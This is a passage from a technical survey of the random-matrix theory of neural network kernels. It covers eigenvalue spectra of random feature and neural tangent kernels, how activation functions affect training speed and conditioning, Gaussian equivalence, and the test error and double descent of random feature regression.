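where μ_s is the semicircle law and μ0 is the limiting spectrum of XᵀX/n0. This is the spectrum of P^(1/2)·S·P^(1/2), where S is a symmetric noise matrix with a semicircle spectrum. To compute it, let ν be the distribution of 1 − θ2 + θ2λ for a random data eigenvalue λ. The Stieltjes transform r(z) then follows from two equations:

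β = −∫ t dν(t)/(z + βt), r = −∫ dν(t)/(z + βt).

The mean squared eigenvalue is 1 for every f, so θ2 changes only the shape of the eigenvalue distribution. If θ2 = 0, the distribution is the semicircle law and does not depend on the data.

Wang and Zhu simulated a cosine activation, which has θ2 = 0, with about 2000 inputs, 2000 samples and 200,000 neurons. They also simulated arctan with n0 = 1000 inputs, m = 1000 samples and n1 = 100,000 neurons, and again with either n0 or m raised to 1500. For each simulation, they plotted the predicted curve over the eigenvalue histogram.

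A wide network approaches its limit slowly. For arctan with n0 = m = 1000 and √(m/n1) = 0.1, the deformed semicircle ends at 3.02, so the largest eigenvalue of K − P is about 0.30, although a typical entry is only about 0.003. Quadrupling the width halves this eigenvalue, and reducing it to 0.03 takes about 10,000 neurons per sample. The histogram of K's eigenvalues approaches its limit at much smaller widths, since the finite width adds only m/n1 = 0.01 to their variance, against 0.91 from the data.

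Replacing P by an explicit matrix of linear, quadratic and cubic terms also requires that the width not grow too fast, because the factor √(n1/m) magnifies the error of this approximation. The product n1ε⁴ must tend to zero, where ε measures how far the samples are from orthogonal.

For a linear target function, Wang and Zhu also prove that random feature regression has the same limiting test error as ridge regression with the kernel P. The nonlinear part of f acts as an additional ridge penalty. The effective penalty, measured against the data spectrum, is

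κ = (1 − θ2 + δ)/θ2.

For Gaussian data with n0 = m, their formula simplifies. With R = √(1 + 4/κ), the test error is 1/R times the signal variance plus (R − 1)²/(4R) times the label-noise variance. The table gives both factors for δ = 0, along with the edge of the deformed semicircle.

| Activation function | θ2 (with θ1 = 1) | edge of the law | factor for the signal | factor for the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
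| linear, x | 1 | 3.08 | 0 | infinite |
| tanh(x) | 0.931 | 2.99 | 0.13 | 1.4 |
| ReLU, centred | 0.733 | 2.72 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| \|x\|, centred | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In this regime, the network learns only linear functions, however wide it is. Any nonlinear part of the target acts as label noise, and learning it requires more samples.

### When the quadratic component enters the bulk

In the two-sample formula, the quadratic component of f contributes a₂²ρ² to each off-diagonal entry of P. For independent inputs, the mean of ρ² produces the outlier already described, while its fluctuations, of about √2/n0, fill the matrix with small entries of variance 2a₂⁴/n0². There are m of them in each row, so they add

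2a₂⁴·m/n0²

to the mean squared eigenvalue. This vanishes in the proportional limit, but it stays constant when m grows like n0². The same count for every degree gives the eigenvalue variance of K, apart from outliers:

θ1²·m/n1 + a₁⁴·m/n0 + 2a₂⁴·m/n0² + 6a₃⁴·m/n0³ + …

The first two terms are the earlier two-number result. In general, the term of degree k matters once m reaches the order of n0ᵏ.

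For centred ReLU with 100 inputs, 10,000 samples and 10,000 neurons, the linear component produces about 100 eigenvalues near θ2·m/n0 = 25. These are only 1% of the spectrum but account for most of the variance. The other 99% of eigenvalues average about θ1 − θ2 ≈ 0.09 and form the new bulk.

*When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows the corresponding split for the feature covariance averaged over Gaussian data, when n1 grows like n0². The quadratic term keeps its structure, while the terms of degree three and higher together act like a multiple of the identity. The bulk should therefore follow the same quartic equation, with a₂² replacing θ2, θ1 − θ2 replacing θ1, and the number of quadratic polynomials, about n0²/2, replacing n0.

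The shape of the bulk still depends on two numbers, but they are different ones. The ratio that sets the shape rises from 0.733 to 0.876 for centred ReLU and from 0 to 0.876 for |x|. For tanh, which has a₂ = 0, the ratio falls from 0.931 to 0, and the bulk looks like pure noise.

### The neural tangent kernel

The neural tangent kernel is the m × m matrix whose entry for two samples is the inner product of the gradients of the network's output with respect to all its weights. For a two-layer network it equals

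K + (XᵀX/n0) ∘ (Y′ᵀD²Y′/n1), with Y′ = f′(WX/√n0),

where ∘ multiplies two matrices entry by entry and D is the diagonal matrix of readout weights. K comes from the gradient with respect to the readout and the second term from the gradient with respect to W.

In the proportional limit, with readout weights of variance one, the results of Wang and Zhu imply that the second term has the same limiting spectrum as θ2·XᵀX/n0 + (E[f′(ξ)²] − θ2)·I. Benigni and Paquette (2025), in *Eigenvalue Distribution of the Neural Tangent Kernel in the Quadratic Scaling*, describe this term's effect in the same limit as a constant shift of K's spectrum, which is accurate only if θ2 = 0.

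Benigni and Paquette's own theorem concerns larger samples, with m proportional to n0·n1 and n1 proportional to n0, so the number of samples is comparable to the number of weights. K has rank at most n1, which is of order √m, so it no longer affects the bulk. The second term is a matrix of inner products between vectors with n0·n1 coordinates, one vector per sample. They prove that its spectrum is the Marchenko–Pastur map, with ratio m/(n0n1), of a fixed distribution.

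For readout weights of ±1, this distribution is that of 4θ3·χ + v, where v is the variance of f′ that its best linear fit leaves unexplained. Let λ₁, λ₂, … be the eigenvalues of WWᵀ/n0. When n1 ≤ n0, about n1²/2 of the n0·n1 directions have χ = λ_i + λ_j for a pair of eigenvalues, n1(n0 − n1) have χ = λ_i for a single eigenvalue, and about n1²/2 have χ = 0. The sums arise because the linear part of f′ makes the gradient depend on the products x_a·x_b. Since x_a·x_b = x_b·x_a, two directions that differ only in the order of a and b combine into one direction with the variance of both and another with none.

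Here too, the quadratic component of f affects the shape of the bulk. If θ3 = 0, as for tanh, the fixed distribution is a single point and the spectrum is a Marchenko–Pastur law. The theorem requires Gaussian W and a continuous f′ that does not grow too fast, so it does not cover ReLU.

### What the readout can learn

Hu, Lu and Misiakiewicz (2024), in *Asymptotics of Random Feature Regression Beyond the Linear Scaling Regime*, calculate the test error when n1 and m grow as arbitrary powers of n0. They draw the samples and weight vectors uniformly from spheres, fix a positive ridge penalty δ and give the target random high-degree coefficients. The Hermite coefficients of f must be nonzero up to the relevant degree, which excludes odd functions such as tanh.

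The readout learns the target in steps, picking up the degree-ℓ part once both n1 and m are much larger than n0^ℓ/ℓ!, the approximate number of independent polynomials of that degree. With 100 inputs, this number is 100 for linear functions, 5000 for quadratic and about 170,000 for cubic. The smaller of the number of neurons, n1, and the number of samples, m, sets the limit. The network performs as if it were infinitely wide when m is much smaller than n1, and as if it had unlimited data when n1 is much smaller than m.

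At the step for degree ℓ, the test error is

F_ℓ²·B + F_{>ℓ}² + (F_{>ℓ}² + σ²)·V,

where F_ℓ² is the variance of the target's part of degree ℓ, F_{>ℓ}² is that of the higher-degree parts, and σ² is the variance of the label noise. The readout has already learned the lower degrees, and the higher ones act as noise. B and V have the same form at every step, and they depend on f only through a_ℓ² and the sum of the later squared coefficients.

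For a network much wider than the sample with m = n0^ℓ/ℓ!, B and V are the factors 1/R and (R − 1)²/(4R) from the ultra-wide regime, with the effective penalty

κ = (a²_{ℓ+1} + a²_{ℓ+2} + … + δ)/a_ℓ².

For ReLU at ℓ = 2, κ is about 0.14 when δ is small. With 100 inputs and 5000 samples, even an extremely wide network misses 18% of the quadratic part, and the noise factor is 0.90. With unlimited samples, there is no noise term, and a ReLU network misses 60% of the quadratic part with 2500 neurons, 31% with 5000 and 11% with 10,000.

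When n1 and m grow at the same rate, the test error peaks at n1 = m if δ is small, as it does in the proportional limit, because the condition number of Y diverges there. Hu and colleagues confirmed the peak in simulations with 50 inputs, for sizes proportional to n0^1.5 and to n0². In another simulation, with 100 inputs and 12,500 samples, the widest networks had the lowest test error. But with too small a penalty and much noise, a network with far fewer neurons than samples can do better.

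### When a Gaussian model gives the wrong test error

Hu and colleagues find the same limits for ridge regression with squared test error in a Gaussian model, which replaces the polynomials of the inputs and of the weights with independent Gaussian variables. In the proportional limit, Gaussian models also work for other losses, such as classification losses. Wen and colleagues show that the equivalence for other losses fails when n1 and m grow like n0² and the target depends on only a few directions of the input.

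Their simplest example is the target h₂(u·x), where u is a unit vector, with ridge regression on all quadratic polynomials. On a new sample, the prediction is approximately

c·h₂(u·x) + s·G,

where c and s are constants and G is an independent standard Gaussian. The first term is a shifted chi-squared variable, so the prediction is skewed. A Gaussian model with matching means and covariances has the right variance and the right correlation with the target, but a bell-shaped prediction. The squared error depends only on means and covariances, so it agrees. The classification error depends on the whole distribution, so it does not.

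In the proportional limit this problem does not arise, because n1 neurons capture only a share of order n1/n0² of the quadratic term. It also disappears if the target is a quadratic function with random coefficients on all pairs of inputs, because such a target is a sum of many small terms and so is nearly Gaussian.

Wen and colleagues tested this with ReLU features, 50 inputs and 1250 samples. One target depended on a single direction, and the other was a random polynomial for which the Gaussian model makes the same predictions. They trained with either the squared loss or the hinge loss, and measured either the squared error or the classification error. The Gaussian model was right in all four combinations for the random polynomial, but for the single-direction target it was right only when they trained with the squared loss and measured the squared error.

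Their remedy is to keep the special direction exact. For a target that depends only on u·x, the feature of neuron j becomes

a₀ + a₁(w_j·u)(u·x) + a₂(w_j·u)²·h₂(u·x) + Gaussian remainder,

where w_j is the neuron's weight vector, scaled to length one, and the remainder is independent of u·x. If the target depends on s directions, this adds s(s + 1)/2 non-Gaussian features, however large the network is. Wen and colleagues prove that the training error of this model converges to that of the random features, and so does the test error under additional conditions.

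The proof makes the strong assumptions that the activation function is a polynomial, the loss is convex and smooth, and a₁ shrinks like a small negative power of n0. The last condition keeps the linear eigenvalues under control, but it excludes any fixed activation function with a linear component. Simulations with ReLU and x² suggest that the result holds more widely.

The correction also changes how many neurons a network needs to classify every training sample correctly. Wen and colleagues measured this threshold with 50-dimensional inputs and 1125 samples, averaging over 60 trials. The labels depended on one direction of the input. The corrected model predicted the threshold closely, but the purely Gaussian model gave the wrong value.

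## What does the spectrum say about how fast a network trains?

When gradient descent trains only the readout, the eigenvalues of M exactly determine the speed of training, but no such rule holds for M when every layer learns. Pennington and Worah's proposal that some activation functions speed up the training of deep networks by keeping the spectrum fixed is therefore a hypothesis, although part of the mathematics behind it has now been proved.

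### Training the readout

Let the vector a hold the n1 readout weights and let y hold the m targets. The training loss is |y − Yᵀa|²/(2m), and its gradient with respect to a is Ma − Yy/m. If a* minimises the loss, then Ma* = Yy/m, so a gradient step of size η turns the error a − a* into

(I − ηM)(a − a*).

Each gradient descent step of size η multiplies the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ. The error grows if ηλ exceeds 2, so the largest stable step size is 2/λmax. The best constant step size is 2/(λmax + λmin). With it, each step multiplies the size of the slowest-shrinking errors by (κ − 1)/(κ + 1), where κ = λmax/λmin is the condition number. Reducing them by a factor of 100 then takes about 2.3κ steps.

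For very small steps, the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ decays like e^(−λt), where t is the step size times the number of steps. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) gives the corresponding bound for a readout with weight decay, where the penalty δ is added to every eigenvalue. The condition number becomes (λmax + δ)/(λmin + δ), so the penalty speeds up the slowest directions by the largest factor.

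The table applies these rules to n0 = n1 = 1000 and m = 2000, using the edges computed earlier. The first three functions have mean zero and θ1 = 1. The last is uncentred ReLU with the same scale.

| Activation function | Largest stable step | λmax/λmin | Steps to cut the slowest error 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear, x | 0.36 | infinite | no bound |
| ReLU, centred | 0.43 | 106 | about 240 |
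| \|x\|, centred | 0.69 | 34 | about 80 |
| ReLU, not centred | 0.004 | about 10,700 | about 25,000 |

Centring ReLU cuts the number of training steps by a factor of 100, and replacing centred ReLU with |x| cuts it by another factor of three. The nonzero mean of plain ReLU creates an outlier near 470 on this scale, and the step size has to be small enough for that one direction. The outlier grows with the width, so doubling all the sizes doubles the number of steps. Plain gradient descent has this weakness, but the conjugate gradient method, which also uses earlier gradients, needs only about one extra step to handle a single outlier.

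When m = n1, the bulk reaches zero for every f, so the condition number no longer distinguishes the functions, but the speed at which they fit random targets still does. If the readout starts at zero, the unfitted share of the targets' variance after k steps of size η is the average of (1 − ηλ)^(2k) over the eigenvalues λ. After 400 steps of size 1/λmax, this share is about 4% for |x|, 6% for ReLU and 15% for the linear function. Nearly all of it comes from the smallest eigenvalues, so the share falls with training time t like t^(−1/2) for the two nonlinear functions and only like t^(−1/3) for the linear one.

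Gradient descent can take extremely long to fit the last directions. In one example in *The Slow Deterioration of the Generalization Error of the Random Feature Model* (2020), with ReLU features and inputs on a sphere, it needs nearly 10¹⁰ time units to reach the solution with the smallest weights. Training can usually stop well before that. For a noisy linear target, *Model, sample, and epoch-wise descents* (2021) gives a formula for the errors at any stopping time.

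The condition number describes training speed for the worst-case target, but the network can quickly fit a target that lies mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, however small the other eigenvalues are.

### Keeping the spectrum fixed through many layers

In a deeper network, each layer applies fresh random weights to the features of the layer before:

Y⁽ˡ⁾ = f(W⁽ˡ⁾Y⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾/√n_{l−1}), with Y⁽⁰⁾ = X.

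If θ1 = 1, θ2 = 0 and n0 = n1, the first layer keeps the Marchenko–Pastur spectrum of the noise inputs. Pennington and Worah conjectured that this continues through any number of layers. An activation function with θ2 = 0 would then keep the whole eigenvalue distribution the same from layer to layer, whereas batch normalisation fixes only its average. They suggested that such a function might therefore speed up training, at least early on, but left testing this to future work.

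They did test the conjecture about the spectrum. They passed Gaussian data through ten random layers, using the same five piecewise-linear functions as in their single-layer simulations, and measured the distance between the tenth layer's spectrum and the one predicted for the first layer. For |x|, the distance shrank towards zero as the width grew. For the other four functions, it levelled off at a positive value, though this value was small when θ2 was small.

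Benigni and Péché proved the conjecture for bounded analytic functions with θ2 = 0, such as the centred cosine. They rescale the weighted sums to keep the same variance in every layer. The limiting law then depends on the width n_L of the last layer, through the ratio n_L/m, but not on the earlier widths. The number of layers L has to stay fixed as the widths grow. The theorem does not cover the function |x| used in the simulations, which is neither bounded nor analytic.

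According to Piccolo and Schröder, the result holds because the correlations around rings of entries vanish when θ2 = 0. The first layer's output is then approximately a matrix of independent entries, so the second layer receives the same kind of input as the first.

Fan and Wang proved a more general version for nearly orthogonal data and functions with bounded first and second derivatives. Their single-layer map applies again at every layer, so for θ1 = 1 the eigenvalue variance v_l of the kernel at layer l satisfies

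v_l = m/n_l + θ2²·v_{l−1}.

With equal widths and m = n0, the variance starts at 1 and converges to 1/(1 − θ2²). For centred ReLU it is 1.54 after one layer and 2.16 after ten. After ten layers it reaches 6 for tanh and 11 for a linear function, while for |x| it stays at 1. This explains why the distances in Pennington and Worah's experiment levelled off, and why a small θ2 mattered so little, since θ2 = 0.1 raises the variance by only 1%.

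### What the first layer discards

With θ2 = 0, the layers preserve the spectrum of noise, not the spectrum of the data, which the first layer erases.

The activation function affects which targets a network fits quickly. If a target follows a direction of the data with ten times the average variance, gradient descent on a very wide layer of centred ReLU neurons fits it 7.6 times as fast as an average target. With centred |x|, gradient descent fits both at the same speed. The next section covers the effect on test error.

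Other activation functions lose the same information more slowly. In a very wide network, a small correlation between two samples is multiplied by θ2 at each layer. After ten layers, 49% of the correlation remains for tanh and 4.5% for centred ReLU. Liao and Mahoney linearise the kernels of deep random networks layer by layer and describe a "curse of depth".

The same shrinkage improves the condition number, and Agarwal, Awasthi and Kale (2020), in *A Deep Conditioning Treatment of Neural Networks*, treat it as an advantage. They assume that f has mean zero and variance one, and that the inputs have length one and no two are nearly parallel. They prove that, in the limit of infinite width, the condition number of the conjugate kernel approaches 1 exponentially fast with depth, at a rate that depends on 1 − θ2, which they call the coefficient of non-linearity. If the network is deep and wide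 enough, gradient descent on the readout reaches a loss within ε of the minimum in a number of steps proportional to log(1/ε).

This theorem is the best support for choosing a small θ2, but it requires a width that grows like a power of the number of samples. In the proportional limit, depth cannot remove the spread in the eigenvalues that comes from having finitely many neurons. With two samples per neuron, the condition number for |x| is 34 at every layer.

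### Biases and batch normalisation

Most networks add a trainable bias to each neuron's weighted sum. Piccolo and Schröder show that if the initial biases are random, no activation function can preserve the spectrum.

Let neuron i add a Gaussian number of variance σ_b² to its weighted sum on every sample. The weighted sums for two orthogonal samples now have correlation r = σ_b²/(1 + σ_b²) instead of zero. Rescale the input of f to variance one, centre f, and let a₁, a₂, … be its Hermite coefficients. The two-sample formula, expanded around r instead of zero, then gives

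θ2 = (a₁² + 2a₂²r + 3a₃²r² + …)/(1 + σ_b²).

None of these terms is negative, so θ2 is zero only if f is constant. The bias creates an outlier near n1·(a₁²r + a₂²r² + …). For |x| normalised so that θ1 = 1, a bias with σ_b = 0.5 raises θ2 from 0 to 0.28 and, with 3000 neurons, puts the outlier near 105.

Piccolo and Schröder tested this in random networks of varying depth and width, with the activation function |x| and two inputs per neuron in the first layer. They measured how far the eigenvalues had to move on average to match the predicted distribution. Without bias, this distance fell in inverse proportion to the width at every depth. With bias (σ_b = 0.5), it did not converge. In networks with 3000 neurons per layer, the spectrum with bias matched the single-layer theory after one layer but diverged from it after several. Batch normalisation made no difference without bias. With bias,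 it reduced the divergence but did not eliminate it.

Their version of batch normalisation multiplies the whole layer by one constant. The standard version treats each neuron separately, subtracting its mean over the batch and dividing by its standard deviation. Subtracting the means also removes the outlier. The remaining θ2 is below 0.3, which by the variance formula would widen the spectrum by less than a tenth. So the theorem rules out exact preservation, but the spectrum may still be approximately preserved. Networks whose biases start at zero also avoid the problem until training changes the biases.

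Batch normalisation does more than Pennington and Worah's comparison suggests. Agarwal and colleagues prove that centring and rescaling f does not change the output of a network with batch normalisation in every layer. Batch normalisation therefore removes the outlier that the mean of ReLU produces, but it does not change the ratio θ2/θ1.

Its effect on the other eigenvalues depends on how unequal the neurons are. Joudaki, Daneshmand and Bach (2023), in *On the impact of activation and normalization in obtaining isometric embeddings*, measure conditioning by the geometric mean of the eigenvalues divided by their arithmetic mean. This ratio is 1 if all the eigenvalues are equal and 0 if any of them is zero. For square Gaussian noise it is 1/e ≈ 0.37. They show that dividing each neuron's outputs by their root mean square raises the ratio by a factor of at least

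1 + Var(s)/(mean of s)²,

where s is the root mean square of a neuron's outputs and the variance runs over neurons. Random neurons without bias have nearly equal s, so the guaranteed gain is close to nothing, in line with Piccolo and Schröder's simulations. With random biases, s varies from neuron to neuron and the gain is larger. The inequality holds for any weights, including trained ones.

Conditioning can also be improved more on real data than on noise. *Theoretical characterisation of the Gauss-Newton conditioning in Neural Networks* (2024) tested a linear network with one hidden layer at initialisation, using 1000 CIFAR-10 images reduced to 64 greyscale pixels each. Batch normalisation clearly lowered the condition number of the Gauss–Newton matrix, which approximates the curvature of the loss in all the weights.

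### The input-output Jacobian

Pennington and Worah also compared their idea with dynamical isometry, a different condition on a random network. The input-output Jacobian of a network with L layers is

J = D_L W_L ⋯ D_1 W_1,

up to the scaling of the weights, where D_l is a diagonal matrix of the slopes f′ at layer l. It describes how a small change in one input affects the output, and its transpose carries gradients backwards. Dynamical isometry means that all the singular values of J are close to 1, and earlier work by Pennington and others had found that this can greatly speed up training. The spectrum of M, by contrast, describes how the features of many samples spread out. Pennington and Worah hoped that θ2 ≈ 0 would add a second kind of isometry to the first.

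For a centred f, the two conditions conflict. The derivative of h_k is √k·h_{k−1}, so E[f′(ξ)²] = a₁² + 2a₂² + 3a₃² + …. If each layer keeps the variance of its features constant, then in a wide network each layer multiplies the mean squared gradient on its way back by

χ = (a₁² + 2a₂² + 3a₃² + …)/(a₁² + a₂² + a₃² + …).

This equals 1 only for a linear function. If θ2 = 0, then a₁ = 0 and χ is at least 2. The table compares both effects over ten layers with Gaussian weights, equal widths, noise inputs and m = n0.

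| Centred activation function | θ2/θ1 | Eigenvalue variance of K after ten layers | χ | Growth of the squared gradient over ten layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| linear, x | 1 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU | 0.733 | 2.2 | 1.47 | 46 |
| cos(x) | 0 | 1 | 2.16 | about 2,300 |
| \|x\| | 0 | 1 | 2.75 | about 25,000 |

The functions that preserve the spectrum of M are therefore the ones whose gradients grow fastest. This growth is a serious obstacle to plain gradient descent in a deep network, though skip connections or a separate step size for each layer could compensate. Rescaling the weights does not help, because χ does not depend on their scale once the variance is constant.

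### Do these activation functions train faster?

When all the weights learn, the neural tangent kernel takes the place of K. Fan and Wang note that its eigenvalues give the rate at which the training error decays along each eigenvector at any given moment, even if the kernel changes during training. Terjék and González-Sánchez (2025), in *MLPs at the EOC*, study this kernel for infinitely wide deep networks with f(x) = ax + b|x|, with the weights scaled so that signals keep their size. They find that the ratio

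b²/(a² + b²)

sets the rate at which the condition number approaches its limit as the network gets deeper. The ratio is 0 for a linear function, 1/2 for ReLU and 1 for |x|, so |x| is the best choice in this family. Since θ2 = a² and E[f(ξ)²] = a² + b², the ratio is also 1 minus the linear share of the mean square. This supports Pennington and Worah's hypothesis, but the functions are not centred, and the theorem concerns the kernel at initialisation, not a training run.

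Richemond and Guo (2019) ran the most direct training test in *Static Activation Function Normalization*. Their method subtracts the constant and linear parts of an activation function and rescales the rest, which turns ReLU into |x| − √(2/π). They trained fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with orthogonal initial weights and no batch normalisation. ReLU networks stopped converging at about 30 layers, while networks with the new function trained with up to 60. With 30 layers of 1024 neurons, ReLU barely converged, and the new function matched the accuracy of tanh after about 25 epochs (passes through the training data).

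These results support using |x|, but they are weak evidence that a small θ2 speeds up training. The tanh networks did as well with a ratio θ2/θ1 of 0.93. Applying the same transformation to other activation functions also sets their θ2 to zero, but it did not bring comparable gains. In narrower networks with 128 neurons per layer, |x| without centring did at least as well as the centred version.

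A short calculation suggests why centring made so little difference. If the orthogonal weights have no extra scale factor and the inputs to a layer have mean square q, the outputs of |x| − √(2/π) have mean square

q − (4/π)√q + 2/π.

Repeating this map drives q to 1/4. At that scale the subtracted constant is too large, and the outputs have mean −0.40. The square of this mean is 64% of their mean square, exactly the same share as for uncentred |x|. After a few layers, neither version has centred features, and neither meets the conditions for preserving the spectrum. By the formula Terjék and González-Sánchez use, 30 layers of uncentred |x| turn two orthogonal inputs into features with a cosine of about 0.99. The conjugate kernel is then very badly conditioned, yet the networks trained.

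Both versions have a slope of ±1 everywhere, so with square orthogonal weight matrices every singular value of J is exactly 1. ReLU has slope zero for half of its inputs, and with the same weights it halves the mean square of the signal at each layer, which shrinks it by a factor of about a billion over 30 layers. The experiment therefore supports equalising the singular values of J more than it supports θ2 = 0.

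Agarwal and colleagues tested a shifted ReLU with its kink near −1.6, centred and scaled to variance one. Fully connected networks with 32 layers of 3000 neurons trained much faster on CIFAR-10 with this activation than with batch or layer normalisation, and reached a higher test accuracy. They needed learning rates of about 10⁻⁵ to remain stable. The activation's θ2 is about 0.98, close to that of a linear function, so 32 layers remove only about 40% of a small correlation between samples. Better conditioning from a small θ2 can therefore hardly explain the faster training.

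Joudaki and colleagues come closer to testing this across activation functions. They prove that layer normalisation together with a nonlinear f drives the matrix of similarities between samples towards the identity exponentially fast with depth, at a rate that depends on the Hermite coefficients of f. In their experiments with standard activation functions, this rate correlated with how fast stochastic gradient descent converged. But the functions also differ in other ways, such as in χ, and a correlation across a handful of them cannot separate the effect of the rate from the effects of those differences.

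Smaller studies of |x| are consistent with either explanation. *Improving Classification Neural Networks by using Absolute activation function (MNIST/LeNET-5 example)* (2023) reports high accuracy and almost no vanishing or exploding gradients on handwritten digits, but an uneven training curve. *A Lightweight and Gradient-Stable Neural Layer* (2021) combines |x| with orthogonal weights to stabilise gradients, and notes that |x| never became popular.

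Testing the hypothesis requires varying θ2 while holding χ fixed, and none of these experiments does that. Suitable functions include (x² − 1)/√2 and an equal mixture of x and the third Hermite polynomial, scaled to variance one. Both have χ = 2, but θ2 is 0 for the first and 1/2 for the second.

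## What does the spectrum say about fitting and generalisation?

The spectrum of M determines how well the readout can fit random targets, but the error on new data also depends on how the target aligns with the eigenvectors. In the proportional limit, the signal-plus-noise model provides this additional information, and the test error again depends on f only through θ1 and θ2.

### Fitting random targets

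Ridge regression chooses the readout weights a that minimise

|y − Yᵀa|²/m + δ|a|²,

where y holds the m targets. The minimiser is a = (M + δI)⁻¹Yy/m. Let Q = (YᵀY/m + δI)⁻¹. Because (M + δI)⁻¹Y = YQ, the fitted values are (YᵀY/m)Qy = y − δQy, so the residual is δQy.

Pennington and Worah take the targets to be independent random numbers of variance one. Nothing connects such targets to the inputs, so the network can only memorise them. Averaged over the targets, the mean squared residual is

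E_train = δ²·tr(Q²)/m,

which is the average of (δ/(λ + δ))² over the eigenvalues λ of YᵀY/m. The readout fits directions with λ far above δ and ignores those far below it.

The Stieltjes transform g gives this average. The derivative of tr Q with respect to δ is −tr Q², and counting the zero eigenvalues gives tr(Q)/m = (1 − γ)/δ + γ·g(−δ). So E_train is −δ² times the derivative of the right-hand side with respect to δ.

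Let n0 = n1 = m, θ1 = 1 and δ = 0.1, and let g denote g(−δ). If θ2 = 0, the Marchenko–Pastur equation becomes δg² + δg = 1, so g ≈ 2.70. Differentiating gives E_train = 1/(2g + 1) = 1/√41 ≈ 0.156. If f is linear, the cubic equation becomes 1 − δg = δ²g³, so g ≈ 3.93 and E_train ≈ 0.285. The quartic gives E_train for the cases in between.

| Activation function | θ2/θ1 | E_train, δ = 0.1 | E_train, δ = 0.001 |
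|---|---|---|---|
| linear, x | 1 | 0.285 | 0.066 |
| tanh(x) | 0.931 | 0.243 | 0.029 |
| ReLU, centred | 0.733 | 0.195 | 0.020 |
| \|x\|, centred | 0 | 0.156 | 0.016 |

A smaller θ2 means better memorisation at every ridge penalty, because the spectrum has fewer eigenvalues near zero.

As δ tends to zero, the training error depends only on the rank of Y. A nonlinear network has an error of 1 − n1/m if it has fewer neurons than samples, and otherwise fits every sample. A linear network with n0 < n1 is limited by its input dimension, so its error is 1 − n0/m if n0 < m and zero otherwise.

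Pennington and Worah checked the full curve of error against the ridge penalty δ with their random quintic polynomials, using half as many inputs as samples. At zero ridge, the error is 0 for nonlinear functions and 1/2 for the linear one when n1 = m, and 1/3 and 1/2 when n1 = 2m/3. The simulated errors followed the theory for values of (θ1 − θ2)/θ2 between 10⁻⁸ and 100. The nearly linear functions behaved like the linear one until δ became very small. When n1 = m, half of the eigenvalues come only from the nonlinear part of f and are about θ1 − θ2 in size, so they do not help the readout fit the data until δ falls below that.

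### Same spectrum, different test error

For targets that depend on the inputs, even the training error depends on the eigenvectors as well as the eigenvalues. It is the sum of (δ/(λ + δ))²·(vᵀy)²/m over the eigenvectors v, so it depends on how much of y lies along each one. The eigenvalues are enough for random targets because these spread evenly over all directions.

The test error depends on the eigenvectors more strongly. If n0 = n1, m = 2n0 and the target is a noiseless linear function of the inputs, least squares on the raw inputs recovers the function exactly, so its test error is zero. The features of centred |x| neurons with θ1 = 1 have the same limiting spectrum as the inputs and give the same training error on random targets. But in the signal-plus-noise model these features are pure noise, unrelated to the target. Predictions fitted with them have γ/(1 − γ) = 1 times the target's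 variance on new data and are uncorrelated with the target. The test error is therefore twice the target's variance, which is double the error from always predicting zero.

### Mei and Montanari's formula

Mei and Montanari (2020), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, calculated the test error of random feature regression in the proportional limit. They draw the inputs and the weight vectors uniformly from a sphere of radius √n0. The target has three parts: a linear function of variance F₁², a random nonlinear function of variance F_{>1}², and label noise of variance σ². For a fixed positive ridge penalty, the mean squared error on the noiseless target converges to

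F₁²·B + F_{>1}² + (F_{>1}² + σ²)·V.

The formula of Hu and colleagues for larger networks and samples has the same form, and the nonlinear part of the target again acts as label noise. Mei and Montanari illustrated this with ReLU features, 100-dimensional inputs and 300 samples. They compared x₁ plus label noise, x₁ + (x₁² − 1)/2, and x₁ + x₁x₂/√2, where x₁ and x₂ are input coordinates. The noise or nonlinear term had variance 0.5 in each case, and the three test errors were nearly the same at every width.

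Their Definition 1 expresses B and V as ratios of long polynomials. The activation function enters through μ1² = θ2 and μ*² = θ1 − θ2, by way of the ratio ζ² = μ1²/μ*². A change of variable makes the formula much shorter. Let

κ₀ = (θ1 − θ2)/θ2 = 1/ζ², u = n1/n0, v = m/n0,

and let h be the effective number of fitted parameters divided by n0:

h = (1/n0)·tr M(M + δI)⁻¹ = u·(1 − δ·g(−δ)).

This is the only quantity that the calculation takes from the spectrum. Next, define t > 0 by

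h = κ₀t + t/(1 + t).

The second term is the share of the n0 input directions that the readout effectively fits. The first counts the parameters it spends on the noise part of the features. (In Mei and Montanari's notation, t = −ζ²χ.) Then

B = v(u + κ₀t²)/Δ,

V = ((1 + t)²h² + t²(u − 2h))/Δ,

Δ = (1 + t)²(uv − h²) − t²(u + v − 2h).

One can find t without the quartic by solving δvt/θ2 = (u − h)(v − h). Mei and Montanari write the penalty as λ, with δ = λn1/n0.

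The theorem holds for any f that has a weak derivative and grows at most exponentially, including ReLU, provided that θ2 and θ1 − θ2 are both positive. Mei and Montanari also prove that signal-plus-noise features built from the same weights and inputs that define the target have the same limiting test error as the nonlinear features. Features from Péché's version could not predict the target, because its inputs are unrelated to it.

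Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel in High Dimensions*, found a simple link between the two errors. If the new labels contain the same noise as the training labels, then

test error = training error / (δ·tr(Q)/m)².

Statisticians call the right-hand side generalised cross-validation. It uses only the spectrum and the training error on the actual targets, so computing the test error requires no separate measurement of alignment. For the |x| network in the table above, δ·tr(Q)/m is 0.270 and the training error on random targets is 0.156, so the test error is 0.156/0.270² ≈ 2.14.

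### Double descent

As width increases, the test error of a random feature model with little or no ridge penalty falls, rises to a peak where the network can just fit every training sample, and then falls again. This pattern is called double descent.

At zero penalty, h is the smaller of u and v, and the formulas simplify. With fewer neurons than samples,

B = A/(1 − γ), V = γ/(1 − γ),

where A is the share of the linear target that the best possible readout would miss with unlimited data. With more neurons than samples,

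V = 1/(γ − 1) + t²/((1 + t)²v − t²),

where the second term is the value for an infinitely wide network. Both factors diverge at γ = 1, that is, at n1 = m.

The test error diverges because the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of M tends to zero as n1 approaches m from either side. Along the corresponding eigenvector, the features hardly vary over the training samples, so the readout needs a huge weight in that direction to fit the labels. The variance is this small only in the training sample. On new data it is at least about θ1 − θ2 in any direction, so the huge weight produces huge errors.

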